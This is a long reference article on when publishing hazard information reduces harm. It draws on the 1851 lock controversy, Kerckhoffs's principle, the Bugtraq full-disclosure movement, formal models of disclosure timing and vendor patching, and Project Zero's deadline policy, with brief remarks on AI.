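# Open disclosure of hazardous information: what software security and pathogen research show, and what carries over to AI

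## Hazard information and the ways of disclosing it

Hazard information is information about a danger that people can use either to reduce the danger or to cause it. Examples include a description of how a lock fails, the genetic sequence of a virus, and a report of a programming mistake in a web browser. Whoever holds such information has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. Computer security researchers have argued about that decision since at least the early 1990s, and biologists who study dangerous pathogens have a similar argument. AI developers now face the same decision when they release models for anyone to download and when outsiders find faults in those models. London locksmiths were arguing about disclosure long before computers existed.

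### The lock controversy of 1851

In mid-nineteenth-century England, the firms of Bramah and Chubb made locks that most people believed nobody could pick. Joseph Bramah's patent lock of 1787 allowed more than 470 million arrangements of its eighteen internal sliders, and from 1801 the firm displayed a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it (Kastner, *National Insecurity*, 2006). Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 and promoted his New York employer's lock by picking those of other makers. On 22 July he picked a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in 25 minutes, in front of eleven witnesses. The Bramah padlock took him 51 hours, spread over sixteen days, and the firm grudgingly paid. Bankers wrote panicked letters to the newspapers, and both firms then improved their locks.

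Some people thought it wrong to discuss all this in public because it might teach burglars their trade. In their 1853 handbook, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, Hobbs and Dodd called this a fallacy. They wrote that rogues "are very keen in their profession" and knew about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. They argued that publication therefore teaches thieves little, but tells owners who don't know their locks are bad that they need better ones. They compared this to newspaper reports on how London milkmen adulterated their milk. Timid readers had feared that the reports would teach milkmen the tricks, but the milkmen already knew them and only the customers learned anything. Hobbs and Dodd also expected open discussion to stimulate invention, and Chubb's response gives some support to this. The firm added teeth and notches that defeated the instrument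 Hobbs had used, although Hobbs and Dodd thought a skilled operator could still find a way to make a false key.

The evidence is mixed on how much the rogues already knew. One of Bramah's employees had worked out how to pick the firm's locks by 1817 and advertised his services to owners who had lost their keys, according to Kastner. Price, a contemporary of Hobbs, noted in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years before the Exhibition. But Price also wrote that very few people knew of it, "fortunately for our safes", and that Hobbs had now taught it to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and the dexterity. If Price was right, the method had been in print for nearly two decades without reaching most thieves, and Hobbs's fame then spread it. Hobbs had a commercial interest in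 the question, since he stayed in London and opened his own lock business.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Thirty years later, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher system in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second, which people still quote in arguments about disclosure, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applies to the tables, code dictionaries and devices that make up the system, but not to the key, the short piece of secret information that the correspondents agree on and can change. Kerckhoffs argued that an army has to give its cipher system to many officers, any of whom may lose it, so a system that needs secrecy is safe only for a few commanders at the top.

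Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Strictly, this is advice on what a designer should assume. It doesn't imply that the designer should publish the design, still less that someone else should publish the flaws of a system whose designer ignored the advice. But Kerckhoffs was willing to publish such flaws himself. In the article that set out the principle, he promised a new way of breaking some of the ciphers then most in use, and he remarked that he did not think himself a bad citizen for exposing a weakness that France's enemies might one day exploit. He had reason to think the weakness was real, because a French staff officer had recently deciphered a military attaché's dispatch in a few hours without the key.

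Kerckhoffs's principle works because cryptographers can confine the secrecy to a key and replace the key after a leak. Many hazards have no equivalent replaceable part. Once a dangerous virus is circulating, for example, nobody can replace the human biology it exploits.

### Four kinds of hazard information

People use "disclosure" to mean at least four different things, and a policy that suits one can be a bad idea for another.

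The most familiar kind of hazard information concerns a flaw in a particular system, such as the Chubb lock. In computing, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. The product normally has a vendor, which is the company or project that makes it and can fix it, even if the product is free. Once the vendor has issued a corrected version and users have installed it, the information loses most of its danger. AI researchers use a wider notion of a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a stated or implied policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. By this definition, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user has a flaw, even though nobody has broken its security.

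Data about a natural hazard are different because a virus has no vendor. The main example is a pathogen's genome, its complete set of genetic instructions. A genome is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and its sequence is the order of those units, which biologists write as a string of letters. The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the coronavirus that causes Covid-19, has about 30,000 units. A laboratory takes a sample from a patient, reads the genome in fragments with a sequencing machine, joins the fragments by computer and uploads the result as a text file, usually with the date and place of sampling. Many laboratories post to GenBank, a US National Institutes of Health database that anyone can search without registering. Others post to GISAID, where users must identify themselves and accept conditions. A laboratory on another continent can start designing a test from the text alone, as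 several did after the first SARS-CoV-2 genome was published in January 2020.

Hazard information also includes methods for making a hazard. Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both protection and deliberate harm. A typical example is a study of what would make an animal virus spread more easily among people. Such a study can help health authorities recognise a threatening strain. It can also describe a danger that does not yet exist, whereas a report on a faulty lock or a circulating virus describes one that already does. No vendor has a fix ready for a new danger of this kind, and the study cannot be taken back once people have read it.

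Finally, someone can release a ready-made tool. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and it spares its user much of the work of understanding the flaw. In March 1997, for example, the software developer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access to a Windows NT machine copy out its scrambled passwords. An open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is also a tool, though a much more general one that most people use for harmless purposes. Its developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

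The four overlap. A posting about a vulnerability often includes an exploit, and someone trying to make a virus would need its genome sequence, among other things. The distinctions still matter because they determine who can act on the information and whether a defence is available.

### The life cycle of a software flaw

A flaw usually begins as a programmer's mistake that nobody notices before the product goes on sale. Suppose an independent researcher discovers it months or years later and reports it to the vendor. The vendor reproduces the problem, then writes and tests a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. On an agreed day, the vendor releases the patch and the researcher publishes a description of the flaw with its number in the CVE list, the industry's shared catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some users install the patch within hours, while others never do. Security researchers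 call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap.

In *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*, Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues studied public records of more than 27,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1996 and 2008. They divided the time users are at risk into three periods. From discovery to disclosure, only the discoverer and an unknown group of others know of the flaw. From disclosure to patch, users know they are exposed and can look for a workaround, but attackers can also look for a way to exploit the flaw. From patch to installation, a fix is available, and this is the only period whose length users control.

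The order of events depends on who finds the flaw and what that person does next. When criminals find it, the usual sequence is discovery, exploit, disclosure, patch, so the vendor starts work only after the attacks have begun. Such a flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before the vendor has a fix or the public knows of it. When a researcher publishes at once, disclosure comes before both exploit and patch, and attackers and vendor start work at the same time. Frei and colleagues thought attackers would usually finish first, since writing an exploit tends to take less time than writing and releasing a patch. When the researcher goes to the vendor first, disclosure and patch ideally arrive together and the exploit comes afterwards. This can fail because of rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw or method by someone else. A criminal may find the flaw while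 the vendor is still working on the patch, or may have known of it all along.

### From silence to full disclosure

Someone who holds hazard information can publish it, keep it secret, or choose something in between. The table lists the main practices, roughly in order of openness.

| Practice | What the holder does | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Tells nobody | A thief finds a flaw in a bank's website and keeps it for later use |
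| Private report | Tells those who can fix the problem and leaves the rest to them | A customer emails a software company about a bug and never mentions it again |
| Embargo | Tells a chosen group, who agree to keep the secret for a set period while they prepare fixes | Five companies whose products share a faulty component hold back their patches until the same Tuesday |
| Coordinated disclosure | Tells the vendor privately first and publishes later, usually by a set deadline | A researcher gives a browser maker 90 days, then publishes |
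| Controlled access | Gives data or tools only to vetted users, under conditions | A laboratory shares a sensitive dataset with researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked |
| Full disclosure | Publishes all details at once, whether or not a fix exists | A programmer posts a flaw and a working exploit to a public mailing list |

The practices overlap. Coordinated disclosure normally includes an embargo. It also relies on the threat of full disclosure because, as Frei and colleagues point out, a researcher can publish everything if the vendor stops answering, and the vendor knows this. They use the older name "responsible disclosure", which many full-disclosure advocates would say assumes the point in dispute. Unlike an embargo, which ends on a date, controlled access may last indefinitely.

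Disclosures also vary in how much detail they give, independently of these other differences. A public warning may say only that a certain program has a security problem. An article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, described many such warnings as too vague for administrators to fix anything themselves. More detail helps both administrators and attackers, and much of the dispute that produced full disclosure was about this.

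### The mailing lists of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, people who found a vulnerability were expected to tell the vendor or the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports on to vendors. CERT later announced that a flaw existed, without explaining it. System administrators complained that vendors were slow to act on the reports. The security blog Shostack + Friends describes one report that stayed with CERT and the computer maker Sun for two full years, despite ample evidence that attackers were using the flaw.

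On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list for the open discussion of vulnerabilities. Anyone could post, and at first the list had no moderator, so nobody could reduce a report to a vague advisory before readers saw it. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe Bugtraq as a major centre of what became the full-disclosure movement. The movement's supporters wanted vulnerabilities discussed in public, partly to help administrators defend their machines and partly to shame vendors into fixing their products. Chasin introduced moderation in June 1995 because there was so much noise on the list.

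Its readers disagreed about CERT. In an April 1994 thread, Todd (1994) announced that his group had stopped reporting to CERT, which he thought had no interest in helping administrators improve their security. Vixie (1994) thought such hostility was misplaced, because CERT had done some good if vendors heard of a bug before everyone else. But he also described problems with private reporting. In his account, attackers generally found a hole and many of them used it before anyone told CERT, after which some vendors wrote a patch and others ignored the report. By late 2000 CERT, by then calling itself CERT/CC, had a policy of routinely publishing vulnerabilities, with a default deadline of 45 days.

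Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, gave the fullest early defence of the movement in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. He used "full disclosure" loosely, for any practice that eventually makes the details public, and said that many people who posted to Bugtraq told the vendor first. He mainly argued that the quiet approach assumes the honest reporter found the flaw first. In his experience, exploits often circulated among attackers for months or years before a vendor heard of the problem. Rauch conceded that publication puts dangerous code into irresponsible hands, but he gave the example of a recent flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Someone had published an exploit while millions of machines were vulnerable, and relatively few of them were attacked. He gave no figures, and he admitted that nobody can easily say what would have happened without the publication.

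Bugtraq became inactive in 2021. By then, many vendors had channels for vulnerability reports and paid rewards for them. In August 2026, Bugtraq announced its return under a new maintainer, Jonathan Brossard, who promised "full disclosure, researcher-first, no corporate filter" (Bugtraq, 2026), as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reported.

### The question

Rauch's admission raises a question that recurs in every later case, which is when openness lowers total harm. Answering it requires comparing what happens with and without publication. If the information is published, some attackers learn something new and some defenders protect themselves in time. If it is not, attackers who already knew it carry on undisturbed, and others may discover it later. The relevant risk from attackers is the marginal risk, meaning what a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Hobbs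 and Dodd in effect put that risk close to zero for locks and judged the benefit to owners to be much larger. They may have been right, since a worried owner in 1853 could buy a better lock. With a method of making a virus more contagious, attackers may know much less beforehand, and defenders may have no protection to buy.

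## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Cryptographers say there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, developed a model of when each slogan holds. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire (2004) introduced the model and argued that both slogans are often wrong.

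### Swire's model

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a model that sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Disclosure helps attackers if it reveals a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It helps defenders if it teaches them a fix or alerts more of them to the problem. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases.

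| | Disclosure does little for defenders | Disclosure does a lot for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps attackers a lot** | Military: the position of the mines around a base | Information sharing: a lead that one agency passes to another |
| **It helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can already look up | Open source: program code that outside experts can check |

Information sharing is a difficult case because the same information can help both defenders and attackers. One example, from an abstract that Farber (2004) forwarded to his mailing list in *Interesting article on security and disclosure*, is the FBI passing material to the CIA that would also be useful to an enemy. The sender therefore wants to reach only defenders, and embargoes and controlled access are attempts to do this.

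*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an unfinished 2001 draft by Swire, attributes the difference between computers and forts to how often an attacker can try. It gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first intruder but won't catch the second if the first survived or a companion saw him fall. A hidden defence loses its value when attackers can attack repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Mass-market software meets all three conditions. Suppose a designer booby-traps eleven of the twelve routes into a program, so that a wrong choice freezes it for good. An intruder with one copy will probably choose wrongly, but one who can buy or steal many copies can try the routes in turn and post the answer on the internet. Surveillance is an exception, because an attacker can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning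 that it is there.

Swire concluded that disclosure also helps defenders more when there are many outside users, no way to tell only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them to act. An army knows who its soldiers are and can order them to change a defence, but a software company may have to reach millions of strangers, and it can hardly explain a fix to all of them without attackers hearing about it.

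In Swire's account, supporters of open source assume that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people. Any of these assumptions can fail, so his account falls well short of endorsing full disclosure. The security experts he interviewed for the 2001 draft suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and get stuck if a step fails. Swire thought that in many cases this slow spread left time to prepare a patch before announcing the problem.

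The model's weak point is that its users have to guess what attackers know. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) objected that the amount an attacker learns from each attack is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. The blog also disputed Swire's comparison with the stock market. Swire thought open-source advocates were making an assumption about attackers similar to some economists' view that share prices already reflect all existing information. But attackers trade information in an underground market, and outsiders can't easily tell how well it works. Swire agreed in a reply that the learning is often hard to estimate. He added that if attackers can manage with merely sufficient information, there is less reason to withhold information.

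*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that Swire slightly missed the point of the cryptographers' slogan. Cryptographers also keep secrets, but they choose ones they can replace, as Kerckhoffs recommended. A navy has to rely on hiding a troopship's route because it cannot encrypt the ship. On this reading, the military and the cryptographers disagree less about secrecy than Swire's opening paradox implies, but they differ in which secrets they can choose.

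A recent mathematical model supports the case for open source. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose which systems to search for flaws. Honest hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell it and usually expect to gain more. If hacker $i$ has skill $s_i$, the chance of being first to find a flaw is $w(s_i)/\sum_j w(s_j)$, where $w$ is a weight that rises with skill and the sum covers everyone searching that system. A closed system takes more effort to examine than an open one, so it attracts mainly people who expect a large reward, and these are disproportionately malicious. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to find a flaw first on a closed system than on an open one. The number of hackers need not be large. If five search a system on average, the chance that nobody searches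 it is below 1%.

The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can search open systems at no cost, and it assumes that their reports lead to fixes. It also addresses only whether to open a system to inspection, which is a different decision from the one facing someone who already has the details of a particular flaw.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) broke Swire's two effects into smaller factors in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They worried that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from software security without checking whether the premises held for AI. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and leaves out the other benefits of publishing science, such as economic growth. A publication could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worthwhile.

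Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what they call counterfactual possession, which means that attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, perhaps by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. Researchers often add that a rival group is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for a journal or a funding body, since every group could otherwise justify publishing on the grounds that others will. It is more debatable for a single researcher, because a rival's forthcoming paper does reduce the marginal risk of one's own.

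Attackers must also be able to absorb the knowledge and apply it. Some never read the research, and others read it but lack the money, equipment or further knowledge needed to apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the result but not capable enough to have found it. The boundaries of the zone depend on what the author releases. Ready-made exploit code widens it to include people with almost no skill. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had widens it to include even highly skilled attackers, who would not have had the insight themselves. A paper, a piece of code and a finished tool can help different people, and an author can release some of them and withhold the rest. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, which may help them avoid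 detection.

The same questions apply to defenders. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, they probably know about it and don't need the warning, but if a system has many hidden weaknesses, a report of one of them is valuable. The benefit also depends on how many more people will look for a solution once they have heard of the problem.

Sometimes there is no solution to find. Shevlane and Dafoe cite viruses that are very difficult to vaccinate against, such as HIV, and drones that can reach an oil plant from too many directions for anyone to block. Their most extreme case is nuclear engineering. If scientists had published their work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have been better able to destroy each other's cities but would have gained almost no ability to protect their own, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone build better bunkers.

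A solution may also exist but not be widely adopted. In a master-key system, one key opens every door of a building and each tenant's key opens only one. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a finding that the holder of an ordinary key could work out the master key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Building owners around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publication was normal in his own field, partly because a software company can often send a correction to every customer overnight.

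### How favourable a case is software?

Shevlane and Dafoe think nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software vulnerabilities. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many programs then update themselves over the internet, and a website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reasonable argument for publishing after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch, not for publishing immediately.

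The part about fixes is true of a web browser but much less true of other products. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, according to which attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. The figure doesn't describe the typical flaw, because it leaves out the many vulnerabilities that nobody exploits widely. But it means a patch that users install within a month comes too late for some of the worst ones. The same paper cites a thought experiment about a flaw in a medical device that is implanted in many patients and whose manufacturer has gone out of business. With no vendor to write a patch, the flaw is more like the master-key problem than a browser bug.

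Organisations also have to spend money on installing fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe's earlier theoretical work examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that their result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence, and a company that spends nothing will lose to an attacker who spends a little.

Several models from 2026 suggest that the advantage depends on the relative speeds of attack and defence, which AI could change. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models open vulnerabilities as a queue. When AI makes attack and defence four times as fast, the queue's typical length stays the same, but when only the attackers have AI it grows substantially. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) questions the assumption that vulnerability discoveries are scarce. If AI systems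 find flaws faster than organisations can check, prioritise and repair them, the backlog itself becomes dangerous. In the numerical example of *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), faster patching eventually makes the discovery of flaws the bottleneck, and the number of successful attacks then grows without limit. These results are calculated from assumed rates and don't measure how quickly real users install patches. They do show that software's status as a favourable case depends on present speeds and could change.

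### A worked example

The following example is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are made up. An honest researcher has just found a flaw that no attacker yet knows. Once attackers know of it, it costs users an amount $L$ for every day they remain unprotected. Attackers may find it independently, with the same small chance $r$ each day. The waiting time until they do then follows an exponential distribution, an assumption that *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also makes about attackers' searches. After $t$ days the chance that they know is $1-e^{-rt}$. Adding up the expected loss over $T$ days of silence gives

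$$L\left[T-\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{r}\right].$$

Publication informs the attackers immediately and attracts more of them, so that the daily loss rises to $aL$, with $a = 3$. If the vendor releases a fix $p$ days later, everyone is exposed for those $p$ days. After that, half of the remaining users install the fix every $h = 20$ days. Their shrinking exposure adds up to $h/\ln 2$, or about 29 days of full exposure. Publishing at once therefore costs

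$$aL\left(p+\frac{h}{\ln 2}\right).$$

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher withholds the details from the public for $T$ days while the vendor prepares a fix, and then both are released together. The total harm is the silence term for those $T$ days plus $aLh/\ln 2$. The table gives the results in units of $L$. Attackers take an average of 1,000 days to find the flaw at $r = 0.001$ and 100 days at $r = 0.01$.

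| Policy | $r = 0.001$ | $r = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Silence for a year | 59 | 268 |
| Publication at once, fix after 30 days | 177 | 177 |
| 90 private days, then fix and publication | 90 | 117 |
| 30 private days, then fix and publication | 87 | 91 |

Over one year, silence does the least harm of any policy if attackers are slow to rediscover the flaw, and the most if they are quick. Silence and a 90-day private period do equal harm at a rediscovery rate of about 0.0017 per day, which gives attackers a 46% chance of finding the flaw within the year. Researchers who have tried to measure rediscovery in real software disagree about how common it is, so we can't tell from the theory alone which rate is realistic.

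The time horizon matters almost as much, because anyone who judges by the first year alone will keep too many flaws secret. At the slower rate, silence does more total harm than the 90-day policy after about 15 months, and its total reaches about 986 after five years. By then attackers probably know the flaw and nobody has fixed it, whereas nearly all the harm from a disclosed flaw occurs within a few months of the patch.

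Publishing at once does worse than coordinated disclosure in both columns. The example assumes that the vendor needs 30 days with or without publicity, so keeping the flaw private for those days does less harm than publishing it. Immediate publication is better only if it makes the vendor much faster, or if attackers already know. At $r = 0.01$, the vendor would have to take more than about 172 days in private, against 30 in public, for publishing at once to be the better choice. Vendors do respond to pressure, and the economists Arora, Telang and Xu built a model around that response. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) summarises the formal work on disclosure timing as finding that neither immediate disclosure nor secrecy is optimal. This fits the example except where attackers are slow and the horizon is short.

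Nearly all the harm under coordinated disclosure comes after the patch. At the slower rate, the harm is about 4 during the 90 private days and 87 while users are installing the fix. If half the remaining users installed it every 5 days instead of every 20, the total would fall from 90 to about 26, well below the harm from a year's silence. A vendor that makes updates automatic could therefore do more good than one that shortens the private period by two months.

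The result also depends on $a$, and three may be too high. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure made attacks come earlier in a vulnerability's life but left their total volume unchanged. Earlier attacks still do more damage if they arrive before the patch. With $a = 1$, however, the 90-day policy leads to harm of only about 33 at the slower rate, which is less than the harm from a year's silence. Hobbs and Dodd went further in their view of lock-picking and thought the thieves already knew. In that case, with $a = 1$, the harm is 59 from publishing at once and 365 from a year's silence.

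If no fix ever comes, publication does more harm than silence. The harm in the first year is 1,095 with publication, against 59 or 268 with silence. A longer horizon doesn't help, and over five years the harm from publication reaches 5,475. Publication remains worse however much rediscovery there is, because in this model it can only give attackers the knowledge sooner and add to their number.

### Conditions that favour openness

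Taken together, the two frameworks and the example suggest that publication tends to reduce harm under these conditions:

- Attackers already know, or will probably find out before the hazard goes away by itself.
- Few people are skilled enough to use the information but not skilled enough to have found it.
- Defenders don't already know, and have the people and money to act when they do.
- A defence exists, or the publication will help someone to make one soon.
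- The defence reaches most of those at risk quickly and cheaply.
- There are too many defenders, or they are too hard to identify, for a private warning to reach them.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. Disclosure can still help defenders when attackers knew fairly little beforehand, if defenders install the fix quickly, as the 5-day case shows. But speed is irrelevant if there is nothing to install. When defenders can protect themselves by avoiding the hazard, publishing a warning without the method can make sense, since people can stop using a faulty lock without knowing how to pick it.

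### What the example leaves out

The example measures everything in average daily losses, which is a poor way to think about a rare disaster. Suppose publication also added a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe with losses of 10 million times $L$. That would add 1,000$L$ to the expected loss from publication, far more than anything else in the table, and nobody could estimate such a small chance with much confidence. This hardly matters for most software flaws. For a method of making a dangerous pathogen, it could matter more than all the other terms combined, and people might reasonably want to avoid the catastrophe even if that meant higher average losses.

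It also undercounts the benefits of openness because it treats every flaw as an isolated event. Other researchers learn from a published flaw and look for similar ones elsewhere. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that publishing a vulnerability, with some additional insight into it, promotes better design. During a year of silence, engineers go on designing products with the same mistake, and the formula leaves out that harm. The formula for immediate publication also leaves out the protection users might gain by switching off the faulty feature before a patch arrives.

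Finally, some attackers prefer secrecy. A spy agency that has found a flaw may use it on only a few chosen targets, because each use risks revealing it. Publication ruins the flaw for that agency but also gives it to criminals who will use it on anybody. The number of attacks could then rise while the harm to a dissident or a foreign ministry fell. A single loss figure $L$ cannot represent this tradeoff, and the person deciding whether to publish would have to judge whose losses matter more.

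## Deadlines that press vendors to fix flaws

Researchers who set disclosure deadlines think many vendors could fix flaws faster than they do, and that the prospect of publication pushes them to do so. They therefore think it is usually wrong to assume, as in the worked example's main comparison, that publicity doesn't speed up a fix.

### Why vendors are slow

When attackers use a flaw in a program, its customers bear most of the loss. Vendors usually disclaim liability in their software licences, and a customer who has trained its staff on one product can't easily switch to another. The vendor loses some sales and reputation, but patching the flaw also costs it money, and a quick patch costs more than a slow one because engineers have to drop other work.

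Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) expressed this as a cost function in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. In simplified form, a vendor that releases its patch $\tau$ days after hearing of a flaw bears a cost of

$$C(\tau)+\lambda D(\tau,T).$$

Here $C$ is the cost of making the patch, which falls if the vendor takes longer. $D$ is the customers' total loss, which depends on the patch date and on $T$, the day the details become public. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that loss that the vendor bears.

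Suppose another day's delay saves the vendor 10,000 dollars and costs its customers 50,000. If $\lambda$ is a tenth, the vendor counts only 5,000 of the customers' loss and waits, although vendor and customers together would be better off with the patch today. If publishing the flaw triples the customers' daily loss, the vendor's share rises to 15,000 dollars, more than it saves by waiting, so it has a reason to hurry. Publication may also raise $\lambda$, because customers who know about a flaw can blame the vendor for leaving it open.

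A vendor that expects a researcher to publish a flaw on day 90 can patch it before then and avoid the extra losses that publication would cause. So the threat of publication does the most good when the researcher doesn't have to carry it out, but it only works if the vendor believes the researcher would.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, Telang and Wattal (2007) tested whether publication costs vendors money by comparing a vendor's share price movement after news of a flaw with what the general movement of the market would have predicted. On average, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value, and it lost more if the flaw was severe or no patch was ready when the news came out. A vendor facing a deadline can therefore avoid part of the loss by finishing the patch first. The study didn't measure how much faster vendors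 work as a result, and volunteer projects have no share price to protect.

Arora, Telang and Xu asked how long the protected period $T$ should be if someone such as CERT/CC chose it in the public interest. This planner counts the whole of the customers' loss and knows that the vendor will react to the deadline. In the notation above, the best protected period satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial D}{\partial T}=(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial \tau}\,\frac{d\tau}{dT}.$$

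The left side is the harm that one more day of secrecy prevents. The right side is the harm that day causes by letting the vendor slow down, excluding the part the vendor already takes into account. The last factor, $d\tau/dT$, is how much later the patch arrives when the deadline is a day later.

If the vendor bore all the losses or could not work any faster, the right side would be zero and the planner should keep the flaw secret until the patch was ready. In other cases the planner sets a shorter period than the vendor would like, and sometimes the best deadline is one the vendor just meets. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer protected period doesn't always lead to a better patch, which weakens the common argument that good engineering needs more time.

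### Measuring the effect of publication

To estimate how vendors respond in practice, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues collected 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. A flaw often affected several vendors, so they had 1,429 pairs of vendor and vulnerability to study. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a patch comes out on a given day if it hasn't come out already. This kind of model can account for a flaw that starts out secret and becomes public weeks later, and it can include cases where the vendor had not released a patch by the end of the study.

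They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. By their estimate, instant disclosure brings patches forward by about 35 days. This effect is large, but it doesn't justify publishing every flaw immediately. In the worked example with quick rediscovery, immediate publication became the better policy only if it cut the vendor's time to patch from more than about 172 days to 30, a saving of more than about 142 days. A deadline can achieve some of the speedup without giving attackers the details on the first day.

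The raw data can seem to show that public disclosure slows patching. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data the researchers had shared, covering 2001 to 2003. Its survival curves, which plot the share of flaws still unpatched over time, show that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than those disclosed only to the vendor.

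The post suggests that selection explains this. People tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed those first. This can hide the effect of publicity. Suppose vendors patch severe flaws in 20 days if they are public and 30 if they are private, and minor flaws in 100 days if public and 120 if private. Publicity speeds up both kinds of fix, but if 80% of the private flaws are severe and 80% of the public ones are minor, the average is 48 days for private flaws and 84 for public ones.

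To correct for this, the post used a regression that controlled for severity, year and type of vendor. It found that patches take 35% longer on average after private disclosure, around 90% longer for minor flaws but only 13% longer for severe ones. By this account, publicity speeds up patches but makes little difference for severe flaws, which vendors hurry to fix anyway.

However, the post's interpretation of its main result seems backwards. The regression models the chance that a patch comes out, so a positive coefficient for private disclosure means faster patches. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source products are also positive, which makes sense only on this reading, because Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that vendors patched both sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the printed coefficients imply that private disclosure made a patch about 2.8 times as likely at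 any moment in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002, and 0.7 times as likely in 2003. Only the 2003 figure agrees with the 2010 study.

This doesn't overturn the study either. Shape of Code calls its own model's quality very poor, with an R-squared of 0.148, and a revised version reached only 0.231. Its data contain 2,081 patch releases, while the study's main sample has 1,429 pairs, so the two analyses don't cover the same cases. A severity score may also miss some of the reasons flaws are published immediately. For example, a researcher may publish immediately because a vendor has a reputation for ignoring reports, and that vendor would have been slow anyway. The 2010 estimate is still the better one, but it describes vendors of more than twenty years ago, and its size is less certain than the headline figure implies.

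### Project Zero's deadlines

CERT/CC's default 45-day deadline was an early attempt to put this kind of pressure on vendors. When Google (2015) compared several such policies, Yahoo allowed 90 days and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, allowed 120. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, had chosen 90 days as a middle course.

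For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when the details of a flaw could come out. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. Google's Project Zero team gives this experience as its reason for adopting a deadline (Project Zero, 2019, updated 2025). The team has changed its rule several times since.

| Start | When Project Zero publishes the details |
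|---|---|
| 2014 | After 90 days, or sooner if the vendor fixes the flaw |
| February 2015 | The same, with up to 14 extra days if the vendor has scheduled a patch |
| January 2020 | After 90 days, even if the vendor fixes the flaw earlier |
| 2021 | 30 days after the patch if it arrives within 90 days, otherwise on day 90 |
| 13 November 2026 | After 90 days, fixed or not |
| 2 February 2027 | After 60 days, fixed or not |
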